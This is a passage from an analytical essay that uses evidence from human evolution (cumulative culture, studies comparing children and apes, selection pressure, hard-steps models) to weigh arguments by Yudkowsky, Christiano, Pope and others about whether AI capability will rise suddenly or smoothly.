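Yudkowsky also expects evolution to reuse general parts. He thinks some types of neuron probably have built-in learning rules that now serve many more purposes than they did at first. But he doubts that evolution reaches general solutions as readily as people do. In one of his parables, creatures evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later to add six to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would not benefit them further. A brain that evolved like this would contain many separate improvements, even if it also had some general learning machinery.

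The number of genetic changes doesn't show which view is right, because a thousand mutations might only enlarge the brain and a single one might alter how it learns. If Cannell is right, most of the changes should affect the number of cells or the time they take to develop. If Yudkowsky is right, more of them should affect cell types, connections and learning rules, and later improvements should do little without the earlier ones.

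*ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL* fit Cannell's view well, because both increase the number of cells that make neurons. *SRGAP2C* looks more like a design improvement, since it changes which signals neurons receive. Cannell could reply that the gene only increases the number of connections and lengthens development, but the more kinds of change count as adjustments, the less his claim rules out. The sample is also biased in his favour, because researchers can count dividing cells in an organoid within weeks of growing it, whereas a mutation that improved a learning rule might leave no visible trace in the tissue.

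The dates give some support to the idea that the changes depended on one another. The copying that produced *ARHGAP11B* happened about five million years ago, and *NOTCH2NL* became active three or four million years ago, yet brain size hardly grew until about two million years ago. The key mutation in *ARHGAP11B* may have come later, and both genes may have had weak effects at first. Or extra neurons may not have been worth the energy they used until something else changed. Better connections from *SRGAP2C* could have made them worthwhile, as Yudkowsky would expect, but so could better food, which would be consistent with Cannell's account.

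A better test would put these genes into the same kind of animal, separately and together. If they form a cascade, the combination should improve learning by more than the sum of their separate effects. Even this test would include only a few of the changes that occurred in human evolution, and the animals' brains would lack the rest.

Cannell also has to explain why humans can do so much more than we would expect from an enlarged ape brain. He argues that language gave each person far more to learn from, by passing on the experience of earlier generations. If he is right, a few adjustments to the brain might have been enough to produce the difference, because much of the improvement took place outside the brain.

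## Whether brains or accumulated culture made the difference

Cannell's emphasis on inherited knowledge is at least partly right. A person born 50,000 years ago had a brain about as large as ours but could not have read a map or designed a bridge. Yet a chimpanzee raised in a modern house, surrounded by modern knowledge, does not learn to do these things either.

| | Little accumulated knowledge | Modern knowledge |
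|---|---|---|
| Ape's brain | A wild chimpanzee | A chimpanzee raised by people, which still doesn't talk |
| Human brain | A hunter-gatherer 200,000 years ago | An engineer |

Changing only an ape's knowledge does little, while changing only its brain produces a hunter-gatherer, who is much more capable than a chimpanzee but far from able to reach the Moon. Most of the gap appears only when both change, so the credit is as hard to divide between them as it was between brain size and wiring. For AI, the more important question is how much a better brain adds when the surrounding knowledge stays the same.

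### How knowledge accumulates

*Cumulative culture* is learned knowledge that people pass on and add to, so that later generations know what no individual could have worked out alone. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to a ratchet. Someone finds a better way to make a spear, others copy it, and the next improvement starts from the better spear. If people copy whoever hunts most successfully, good methods can spread and improve even if nobody understands why they work.

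Knowledge can also disappear. People in Tasmania stopped making some complex tools, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes this to their small, isolated population. When few people have a skill, it can be lost if a few of them die early or their pupils learn it badly.

A simple model shows how inheritance raises what a brain of fixed quality can do. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge by its own efforts and inherits a fraction r of everything the previous generation knew. Its knowledge settles at 1/(1 − r) units:

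| Fraction passed on | Knowledge of each generation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit |
| 0.5 | 2 units |
| 0.9 | 10 units |
| 0.99 | 100 units |

People with 100 units of knowledge are no better at discovering things than people with one. But a brain that copies more accurately could have raised r from 0.9 to 0.99, in which case a slight change in the brain would have increased knowledge tenfold.

Knowledge also helps people make discoveries. Suppose that for each unit of knowledge one generation has, the next discovers g more. Knowledge then levels off if r + g is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. With r = 0.9 and g = 0.09, it levels off at 100 units. With g = 0.11, it eventually grows by 1% per generation and doubles about every 70 generations. These numbers are invented, but they show how two species with similar brains could end up with very different amounts of knowledge.

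### Pope's comparison of learning and selection

Pope, who credits culture with the sudden acceleration of human progress, estimates how much faster it is than natural selection:

1. A brain makes at least two learning updates per second.
2. Over a 20-year generation, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates.
3. Natural selection updates the species' genes once in the same period.
4. If one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives in its culture, that is worth about 120,000 updates.
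5. Culture therefore advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

Pope puts the gain at about nine orders of magnitude, or a factor of a billion, in a reply to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. This matches the 1.2 billion updates before the loss in step 4, which brings the gain back to five orders of magnitude.

The comparison treats one update to a brain and one update to a species' genes as equal amounts of progress. Pope considers this generous to evolution, because a brain probably learns more from each update. But a genetic update reflects the lives and deaths of a whole population, and it can shift thousands of gene variants at once. If each surviving brain update is worth one bit and selection also adds one bit per generation, culture is about 100,000 times faster. If selection adds 600 bits, the upper limit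 calculated from Hledík and colleagues' example, culture is only about 200 times faster. These figures also assume that one part in 10,000 of learning survives, a fraction nobody has measured. If it were one part in 10 million, genetic evolution at 600 bits per generation would be faster than culture.

Even bits are a poor common unit for comparing genes and culture. A genetic change that makes people better at copying others affects everything they learn, while knowing where a spring is only helps them find water.

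The calculation also fails to explain the timing. It assumes that knowledge accumulated at the same rate in every generation. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and farming began about 12,000 years ago, so at a constant rate, 96% of all human knowledge would have accumulated before the first farms. The actual rate must have risen enormously as larger populations, better tools and eventually writing made it easier to keep and extend what people knew.

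Chimpanzees are a bigger problem for the calculation. They also learn throughout their lives, so by Pope's count they would match natural selection if they passed on one part in a billion of what they learn. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) reports evidence that chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands, perhaps millions, of years. If fast learning and some inheritance were enough, their culture should have advanced far faster than their genes.

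Pope is still right that people can change how they live much faster than selection can change their genes. Farming, cities and science all arose within about 500 generations, too few for many genetic improvements to spread one after another. His figure of 100,000 adds little to that observation.

### Toddlers and apes

If accumulated knowledge explains most of the gap, young children who have not yet absorbed much of it should be no better than apes at most things. But they should already be better at learning from others, because that is how they will acquire the knowledge. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this prediction on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each took 16 kinds of test over three to five hours. Some involved objects, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing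 a tool that would work, and others involved people, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

| Success rate | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tests | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing towards a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

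The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tests overall, but the children did twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, not just more general intelligence.

This result depends heavily on the copying test, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the social score and produces about 25 of the 38 points between children and chimpanzees. If the score included only the other social tests, the gap would be 20 points. The children also did better at following gaze, understanding intentions and some tests of cause and effect, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden, although The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* says that they did better only at social learning. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human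 skill could therefore be a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

The age difference between the groups is a serious weakness. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old, with an average age of 10. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) point out in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that no ape in the study was as young as the children. A tie between toddlers and much older apes doesn't show that the two species' brains are equally good at physical problems, because the children had most of their development ahead of them.

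A later study, *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber 2014), compared 48 children between about two and four with a similar number of chimpanzees and bonobos of matching ages. At two, children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, but by four the children were ahead, while the apes had not improved. The children already led on social tasks at two, and their lead grew.

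This is what we would expect if children use their social skills to learn everything else, but also if human brains keep developing for longer, as brain scans suggest. By the age of four, the children had had two more years of both brain growth and teaching, so the study cannot separate their effects.

The tests may also be too crude to detect differences between brains. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. A macaque's cortex is about a third the size of a chimpanzee's. If the tests hardly detect that difference, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence of what a larger brain adds.

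The social gap is also open to question. Leavens and colleagues object that researchers typically test apes through cage bars, and that most of these apes have had little experience of human gestures, which children see every day. In an earlier study, children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object, but the two apes that had grown up with people did about as well as the children. In another study, human infants less than two metres from a toy often pointed at it, while apes six metres from food always moved closer before gesturing. When Leavens and colleagues placed food about as close to 166 chimpanzees as the toy had been to the infants, about half of the chimpanzees signalled from where they were, as about half of the infants had.

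Michael Tomasello, who took part in the 2007 study, has since written that apes understand more about other minds than researchers once knew. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) reviews evidence that they understand others' goals, perceptions and knowledge, and use this understanding to compete. Apes can apparently work out what others know without becoming good at learning it from them.

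The experiments are good evidence that human children are unusually ready to copy and communicate, but they do not show that human brains are otherwise no better than apes' brains.

### The delay before farming

The archaeological record is better evidence for culture. Early members of our species already had brains about as large as ours, but people lived by hunting and gathering for hundreds of thousands of years. Farming later began separately in the Near East, China and the Americas, among populations that had lived apart for thousands of years. A new mutation could hardly have spread to all of them shortly before they began farming. More likely, people everywhere already had the necessary brains, and a warmer climate, growing populations or accumulated knowledge made farming worthwhile.

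Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, takes this as evidence that the decisive change happened in society rather than in individual brains. He names two things that humans have and chimpanzees lack: symbolic language, which can express complex ideas, and technology that each generation improves. In his view, both developed to their present power after early humans appeared, not when our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, and each strengthened the other. Writing and telescopes, for example, extended what people could know, and that knowledge led to better instruments.

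Brain wiring could have improved later without leaving evidence in skulls. The period from 300,000 to 50,000 years ago lasted about 10,000 generations. If each improvement took 1,000 generations, that was enough time for about ten that depended on one another and many more independent ones. People at the start of the period might therefore have been much worse at learning than people at the end. But wiring shared by everyone alive today must have evolved before human populations spread across the world, so it can't explain why the greatest changes came in the last 12,000 years.

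### Feedback between genes and culture

Culture and brains also shaped each other. In Henrich's account, individuals who learned well benefited more from useful knowledge about hunting, cooking and toolmaking. Selection then favoured larger brains and better social learning, which allowed groups to build up more knowledge. This feedback could have provided the lasting benefit from learning that González-Forero and Gardner's model required.

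Such a feedback loop is hard to start. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal that learns only on its own soon runs out of things worth learning. Selection will favour a bigger brain if there is already a lot of knowledge to learn from others, but a species without big brains has trouble building up that knowledge.

Henrich suggests that moving from trees to the ground helped our ancestors overcome this problem. Their hands were free, and they could find tools that others had left behind. Predators forced them into larger groups, with more individuals to copy. Larger groups may also have encouraged males and females to form lasting pairs, which gave children more relatives who could feed and teach them. With that help, mothers could raise children whose brains grew slowly. Henrich describes this history as speculative.

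Other feedback loops could have produced large brains. Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?* describes a mathematical model in which babies with large heads must be born early to survive birth. Babies born early are more helpless, so only clever parents can keep them alive, which favours even larger brains. This loop requires no accumulated knowledge, but it starts only if brains are already big.

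The helplessness of human babies might also explain why humans learn so much from others. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that human babies, who are alert long before they can walk, spend that time watching their caregivers and keep the habit. Young chimpanzees, by contrast, can soon move around and explore by themselves. If the hypothesis is right, slow physical development could have made humans better at acquiring culture without a new learning mechanism in the brain.

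In Henrich's account, culture contributed to the evolution of the brain itself. Selection could still have made individuals much better at reasoning or planning, because culture gave them more to reason about. His account also supports Yudkowsky's later view that selection on intelligence strengthened over time.

### Why only humans took off

In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human culture with animal culture and with other ways in which parents influence their young, and concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. Humpback whale songs, for instance, spread between groups and become more complex over time, according to ASU News. Researchers used to think that only humans had cumulative culture, which would have made the difference between humans and other animals simple to explain.

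Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture is special because it is open-ended. According to The Conversation, an animal's culture covers a few activities, such as courtship or feeding, while human culture keeps extending to new ones. A whale song can become more elaborate but remains a song, whereas human toolmaking led to clothing, boats and eventually computers.

Some researchers still doubt that animals have cumulative culture. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that most of the proposed cases do not show a lasting increase in complexity. It also suggests that open-ended culture may require individuals who can set new goals, combine ideas and reason by analogy. If it does, the new account of culture also implies that brains made some of the difference.

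The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit raises a related objection to Pope. Many species pass on information outside their genes, through imitation, teaching, chemical signals or changes to their surroundings. Monkeys have many "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Kulveit thinks these could let parents pass a great deal of information to their young. If inheriting more of what parents had learned was so valuable, he asks, why didn't other animals with the means to do it advance as rapidly as humans did?

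Pope replied that the other channels are full. They give each generation a fixed advantage, whereas human culture can keep adding to what it passes on. This resembles the difference between levelling off and growing without limit in the model above. Pope's reply describes the threshold accurately but doesn't explain why humans crossed it. Kulveit also doubts that the channels are full. He thinks animals could pass on more but gain too little from doing so.

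Kulveit suggests that the crucial step might have been something like symbolic language, which makes better use of existing channels, much as a modem can send far more through an old telephone line without any change to the wire. Such a step could be small and sudden, even if the abilities that made it possible had developed slowly. He therefore thinks that the cultural explanation could make a sudden jump in AI more likely, not less.

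### Whether the gain could happen again

Yudkowsky considers the possibility that culture was a one-time gain, since a species can only begin to share knowledge once. If that gain explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, better brains or algorithms might never produce another as large.

He replies that individual intelligence still matters, because even chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably never understand linear algebra. He adds that humans may have gone only a small part of the way toward sharing skills, since we can describe a skill to someone else but can't copy it into their head, whereas AI systems might be able to.

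However, the first 1% of sharing could be worth more than all the rest. Suppose a society can achieve only as much as its best-informed member, who can use all of their own work and a fraction of everyone else's. In a population of 100 million:

| Fraction of others' work shared | Work available to the best-informed member |
|---|---|
| None | 1 person's |
| 1% | about 1 million people's |
| All | 100 million people's |

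Sharing the first 1% multiplies the total by a million, while sharing the other 99% multiplies it by only a hundred. A thousand AIs that shared everything would still be far behind 100 million people who shared 1%. Yudkowsky answers that if the first step was worth so much more than later ones, the printing press should have mattered less than it seems to have. He also considers a different threshold, the ability to understand every idea, and doubts that humans have crossed it, because many people try and fail to learn linear algebra.

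He accepts that humans have crossed important thresholds but thinks it very likely that more remain. People can't rewrite their own mental machinery, expand onto new hardware or carry out very long chains of reasoning without errors. This is a reasonable argument for expecting further gains, but it relies on what machines could do, and human evolution does not show how much those gains would be worth.

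Vinding argues that going from no science to science, or from no cumulative technology to some, is a step from zero to one that nobody can repeat, and that later improvements are only differences of degree. But hunter-gatherers 50,000 years ago already had language and technology that they could improve, and most of the growth in human power came afterwards. If the leap came as late as he says, differences of degree can be enormous.

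How we divide the credit between brains and culture therefore affects what the human case suggests about a single mind. If most of it belongs to individual brains, a modest change in design made each mind far more capable, and something similar could happen to one AI system without help from others. Chimpanzees' failure to learn language from people is the best evidence here that brains differ in an important way, but it does not show how much more a human could do alone.

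If accumulated knowledge made most of the difference, individual intelligence may never have jumped suddenly. Pope thinks that human ancestors' individual abilities rose smoothly as their brains improved, and that the results became dramatic only when knowledge began to build up. If so, an AI slightly better than people would be like one more talented colleague, with access to the same written knowledge as everyone else.

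The evidence best fits a combination in which changes in the brain made open-ended culture possible and culture then produced most of the visible difference. If so, a small change in design can have huge effects, but they appear across a population over many generations, and the first individuals with the change may hardly stand out. The closest parallel in AI would be many systems that keep what they learn and build on one another's work. Their "generations" could be much shorter than human ones, so the jump might still be quick, but a test of any one system could miss it.

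## Whether the last steps to human intelligence were easy

Whether human intelligence owes more to brains or to culture, selection had to change the brain first. Yudkowsky argues that these changes did not become much harder to find as hominids became more intelligent. His critics suspect that selection on brains had become much stronger, that the changes had never arisen before, or that our ancestors were extraordinarily lucky.

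### Whether each gain took longer

Yudkowsky's dates count against a steep fall in returns. If returns had fallen tenfold after *Homo erectus*, the last 1.8 million years would have brought only about 6% as much improvement as the 3.2 million years before them. That is hard to believe, because by the end of the later period people could talk, sew and paint.

A milder decline would be much harder to rule out, because nobody can measure how clever a fossil was. Yudkowsky reads a graph of hominid brain sizes as a straight line or a slight upward curve, but the shape depends on the scale. Tattersall and colleagues' averages give these rates of growth:

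| Period | Growth per million years | Growth per million years, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* to early African *Homo erectus* | 205 ml | 39% |
| Early African *Homo erectus* to living humans | 316 ml | 35% |

Growth in brain size sped up in millilitres but slowed slightly in percentage terms. Problem-solving ability could follow either measure, or depend mostly on wiring that leaves no trace in a skull. Without a unit of ability, "equal gains" has no fixed meaning, so the fossils can be evidence against a collapse in returns but not against a gentle decline.

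Yudkowsky has another argument, which doesn't depend on dates. If returns diminished steeply, he would expect other species to have nearly caught up with us. Suppose the human line always undergoes twice as much selection for intelligence as the chimpanzee line:

| Selection on the human line | Selection on the chimpanzee line | Gap if ability grows in proportion to selection | Gap if each doubling of selection adds one unit |
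|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The leader keeps pulling away if returns are proportional, but stays one unit ahead if they diminish steeply. Yudkowsky applies this to language, arguing that if full grammar had been far harder to evolve than protolanguage, a simple use of words without grammar, then chimpanzees should have had time to evolve protolanguage while our ancestors were still evolving grammar. He compares intelligence with poison. Many species are poisonous, but none has poison so much better than its nearest rivals' that it has taken over.

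But the model assumes that chimpanzees were under selection for the same abilities. If there was almost no such selection, their abilities would have stayed the same whatever the returns. A clever species can also get rid of its competitors, which a poisonous one usually can't. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) suggests that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among hominins or other primates, and that our species then "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche. A small advantage could be enough for a species to take over a niche in this way.

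The fossil record partly supports them. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago, so we had a near competitor until recently. Yudkowsky could reply that Neanderthals inherited most of their intelligence from the ancestors they shared with us, so they are a poor example of a separate lineage catching up. Even so, the fact that only one such species is alive today is better evidence about the last 50,000 years than about returns to selection over millions of years.

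### Stronger selection on brains

Elapsed time is a good measure of optimization only if selection stayed about equally strong, and Yudkowsky thinks that selection on hominid brains almost certainly grew stronger. He considers an extreme case in which it became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. The 1.8 million years since then contain about 72,000 generations, which would equal 72 million generations at the old strength. Worden counts about 100 million generations in all of animal evolution. In that case, the step from *Homo erectus* to us might have taken nearly as much optimization as all the animal evolution before it, and would be no evidence that intelligence requires little optimization.

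A thousandfold increase is unlikely, though. The total selection a species can undergo is limited, so selection on brains must grow mainly by taking a larger share of it. It could grow a thousandfold only if brains had received no more than 0.1% of the total before. If they had received a tenth, the share Worden assumes for illustration, selection on them could have become at most ten times stronger. The 250,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees would then be equivalent to at most 2.5 million earlier ones, or 2.5% of animal evolution. Harsher conditions or more unequal reproduction could also have raised the total, so the limit isn't strict.

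Selection may have intensified again recently. Yudkowsky cites a 2007 paper by Hawks and colleagues, who found signs that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began. Farming is only about 480 generations old, so even at that rate the change would equal that of about 48,000 earlier generations. Much of that change probably concerned milk, wheat and skin colour.

Yudkowsky accepts all this. If selection on brains grew much stronger, then large gains came from a large amount of optimization, and returns may have been merely proportional. We then don't need to suppose that improvements became easier as brains got better. But he rejects the combination of a small gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans, a great deal of selection, and a steep fall in how much each new mutation improved fitness.

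His reason is again that brains would then have almost stopped evolving. If a new mutation's typical advantage fell to a tenth of its former size, only a tenth as many would spread and each would help a tenth as much, so progress would slow to a hundredth of its former rate. Variants already in the population could still change in frequency.

The argument is also about fitness, and Yudkowsky makes an exception for sexual selection, which can greatly reward a slight gain in intelligence. An AI working out how a protein folds gets no such reward for being slightly better than other AIs.

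The exception may be wider than he suggests. The same thing happens in any contest where the reward goes to whoever is ahead, including politics, deception and fights over status. Yudkowsky has guessed that outwitting rivals drove much of the selection on hominid brains. If he is right, fitness returns could have stayed high while cognitive returns fell, and the steady growth of brains is weaker evidence of how hard it is to improve a mind.

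### Whether evolution had been trying

Christiano argues that the last steps were fast because chimpanzees were never under much selection for technology or shared knowledge. Simple changes that would have made them much better at both could therefore have gone untried for millions of years. Once our ancestors' way of life made these abilities useful, the easy improvements would have come first, and progress would have been rapid.

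On this account, evolution steadily improves the traits it selects for, and only other traits change abruptly. Christiano points out that the same is true of technology, where features that nobody is trying to improve often change quickly as a side effect of other work. He gives two reasons why selection was slow to reward intelligence. Selection does not respond to what an animal's distant descendants will need. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even if their group gains a lot. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so he expects usefulness to rise smoothly.

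The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrated the idea in a discussion of Ngo's essay. Suppose someone studies physics for years and then takes up abstract algebra because a physics problem requires it. Their practice with mathematics makes the algebra easy to pick up, so their skill in algebra jumps suddenly without a similar jump in physics. It would be odd to blame the jump on an oversight in how they had studied, because they had not been trying to learn algebra.

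#### Ngo's doubts

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two claims. One is that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo thinks is 50% likely. The other is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their systems, which he thinks is 30% likely.

Ngo considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and estimates how likely each is to be the main one:

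| Possible reason | Ngo's estimate |
|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful without better general and social abilities | 40% |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% |

Only the 45% case fits Christiano's argument well. Language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners have to trust what they hear, so selection on individuals could easily have missed its benefits. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often starting among close relatives, and Ngo finds it hard to see why an even more valuable kind wouldn't have evolved the same way.

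In the other two cases, the jump comes from the abilities themselves. Ngo mentions research suggesting that slightly more accurate copying makes culture far more valuable, as in the earlier model of inherited knowledge. Culture could therefore suddenly become much more valuable to a species whose general abilities improved steadily, even if selection had favoured culture from the start. AI systems might cross a similar threshold.

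Ngo also doubts that developers will do much better than evolution at finding simple improvements. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized early neural networks in their book *Perceptrons*, much of the field dismissed the approach, which later transformed it. He suspects that nobody would have predicted the huge benefits of cultural learning by looking at chimpanzees. AI Impacts has found that sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, but Ngo sees reasons why AI could differ. If researchers overlook an idea while computers keep getting faster, the idea may have a much larger effect when someone tries it. Developers also understand little of what happens inside a neural network. Because they often cannot specify the ability they want, they may repeat evolution's mistake by training a system on whatever is easy to measure and hoping that other skills follow.

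On the other side, he mentions that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, while an animal has to do everything for itself. An AI that is good at only part of a job can therefore still be useful.

One reader pointed out that if Christiano's argument needs both claims and they are independent, these estimates give it only a 15% chance of being right. Ngo replied that he had changed his mind only slightly, because he was answering an objection to an objection, and that many steps into the debate he was no longer confident that anyone was arguing about the right thing.

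Shah thought that Ngo had chosen the wrong claims. He argued that there must be simple changes that lead from an ape to a human, or humans would not have evolved. He also thought it mattered little whether people are better designers than evolution. Even clumsy developers would make fairly continuous progress if they always judged their systems by usefulness. Cleverer ones might cause more sudden jumps, as happened when deep understanding led to nuclear weapons. He asked Ngo whether a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours would have more offspring. If not, selection would not have favoured culture, however valuable a whole civilization might be.

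In reply, Ngo clarified that by a simple change he meant one that moderate selection for early forms of culture could bring about in, say, 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations. That is enough time for only about four mutations that each depend on the one before, but more than enough to shift traits that many genes influence, such as patience or attention to others. The answer to his question therefore depends on which kind of change made the difference, which nobody knows.

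Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys over many generations for progress toward a technological civilization. Ngo leaned slightly toward thinking the monkeys' progress would be about as abrupt as ours. Shah expected it to be smoother, at least if the breeders also rewarded early signs of intelligence and culture. This seems to me the clearest statement of the disagreement. No existing experiment comes close to settling it; the guppy breeders, for instance, selected for brain size rather than social learning.

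#### Small steps and steep slopes

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a more general objection to Christiano. Evolution moves in small steps because offspring differ only slightly from their parents. If intelligence still rose sharply, there must be places where a small change in design makes a big difference. Aiming directly at intelligence would not necessarily avoid these places, and a process that always moves in the direction of fastest improvement might be more likely to reach them than one aimed at something else. The essay adds that AI developers have mostly aimed at narrow substitutes for intelligence, such as skill at a particular game.

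This objection would be stronger if intelligence had risen sharply within single steps. The rise took many thousands of generations, so each step could have been tiny, and we can say only that progress was fast compared with the hundreds of millions of years before. A comment under the essay makes much the same point in Christiano's defence, that if evolution began selecting for general intelligence only recently, its progress since then could have been both fast and continuous.

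#### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky responded to Christiano in September 2021, commenting on the essay as he read it, and MIRI (2021) published the exchange that November. He accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim at general ability, but thought Christiano's explanation did not change the most important fact. Selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, yet those brains could also build nuclear power plants. So a fairly small change to an ape's brain, he argued, made it capable of mastering a huge range of subjects at once, whether or not evolution selected for that.

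He said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but less than 10% of our impact on the world. This is slightly unfair, because it compares an individual's brain with a civilization's achievements.

The two also disagree about how much one example can prove. Christiano's argument can be put as a calculation:

1. Let p be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that a change in what selection favoured would produce a jump like ours even if intelligence normally improves smoothly.
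2. If intelligence does improve smoothly, the probability of seeing such a jump is then at least p.
3. If intelligence naturally comes in jumps, the probability of seeing one is at most 1.
4. Seeing a jump therefore multiplies the odds in favour of natural jumps by at most 1/p.

Human evolution can at most double those odds if p is one half, but it could multiply them by twenty if p is one in twenty. Yudkowsky replied that explanations invented to deal with an awkward fact often start with a low probability. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then looking for reasons to set aside the clearest counterexample.

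I doubt that p is very low. There are independent reasons to think the rewards for intelligence changed, including life on the ground, larger groups and tool use. These would have made learning from others more valuable to our ancestors than to a chimpanzee in a forest. But Yudkowsky is right that changing the rewards can't create an ability out of nothing. It must have been possible for small changes to an ape's brain to produce much more general intelligence, which Christiano's argument also assumes. The remaining dispute is whether developers looking for such changes will find them one at a time, with modest effects, or several at once.

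### Hard steps and lucky planets

All of these arguments depend on what happened on Earth being typical, but our ancestors may have been extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every civilization that looks into its past will find that evolution produced intelligence.

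#### How much our existence shows

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence for either possibility. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who exists in their reference class, the group of observers they count themselves among. Before they learn their room numbers, they should consider heads and tails equally likely. Someone who then learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms should be about 99% confident of heads, because everyone is in those rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails. In the case of evolution, our existence alone gives us no reason under this assumption to think that intelligence evolves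 easily, because all evolved observers come from planets where intelligence evolved.

The *self-indication assumption* adds that our existence favours hypotheses on which more people like us exist. In the story, people should start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, then consider the two equally likely after finding themselves in one of the first ten rooms. In the case of evolution, the assumption favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily by a factor of up to 10^1000, which would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will find this hard to accept. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks there is even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do.

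Someone who rejects the self-indication assumption has to look for evidence that luck could not have distorted, such as the timing of events in Earth's history.

#### Locks with a time limit

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human-like intelligence is probably rare. He compared the time it took to evolve on Earth with the time the Sun would keep Earth habitable, and found that they differ only by a factor of about two. He saw no reason for the time evolution typically needs to be close to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically took much less time than the Sun allows, we should have appeared much earlier. If it typically took far longer, nearly all planets would run out of time and the few that succeeded would tend to do so late, which fits our own late arrival.

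Carter suggested that intelligence depends on one or more *hard steps*. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he describes a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time". Steps that are likely to happen quickly have little effect on the outcome.

Hanson illustrated the consequences in 1998 with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Each person has one hour to open five locks in a row by guessing combinations. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from people who open all five. One successful person might report times of 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest times probably belong to the two easiest locks, but the other three are so similar that we can't tell which lock takes 100 hours on average. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take successful people 0.2 or 0.3 hours.

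Yudkowsky gives a simpler case that shows why. Suppose lock A takes anything from 0 to 200 hours, with every time equally likely, and lock B takes anything from 0 to 20. Someone opens both within two hours. The chance that A took between 1.5 and 1.6 hours and B between 0.4 and 0.5 is

0.1/200 × 0.1/20 = 1 in 400,000

Swapping the two times gives exactly the same chance, so among the people who succeed, lock A takes no longer on average than lock B, even though it is ten times as hard.

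The same holds approximately for any number of hard steps. Among the planets that succeed, the steps fall like random points on a line, so n steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 parts of equal average length, the last of which is the time left after intelligence appears. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, which limits how many there can have been. If four fifths of Earth's habitable period has passed, and intelligence requires seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as we did. With 100 hard steps, the figure is about one in five billion. Our ancestors could have been lucky in a few very unlikely events, but luck could not have sped up hundreds of small improvements to the brain.

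#### The last few million years

Hard steps tend to be far apart, so one is much easier to overlook early in the history of life than near the end. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. The average gap between them is about 840 million years, and the shortest is at least 500 million.

The split from chimpanzees was only about six million years ago. Suppose there were five hard steps in Earth's 4.5 billion years, and the last could not begin until certain conditions were in place. The chance that it would then follow within w years is roughly 1 − (1 − w/4.5 billion)⁴:

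| The last step became possible at | Years ago | Chance that it would come this soon |
|---|---|---|
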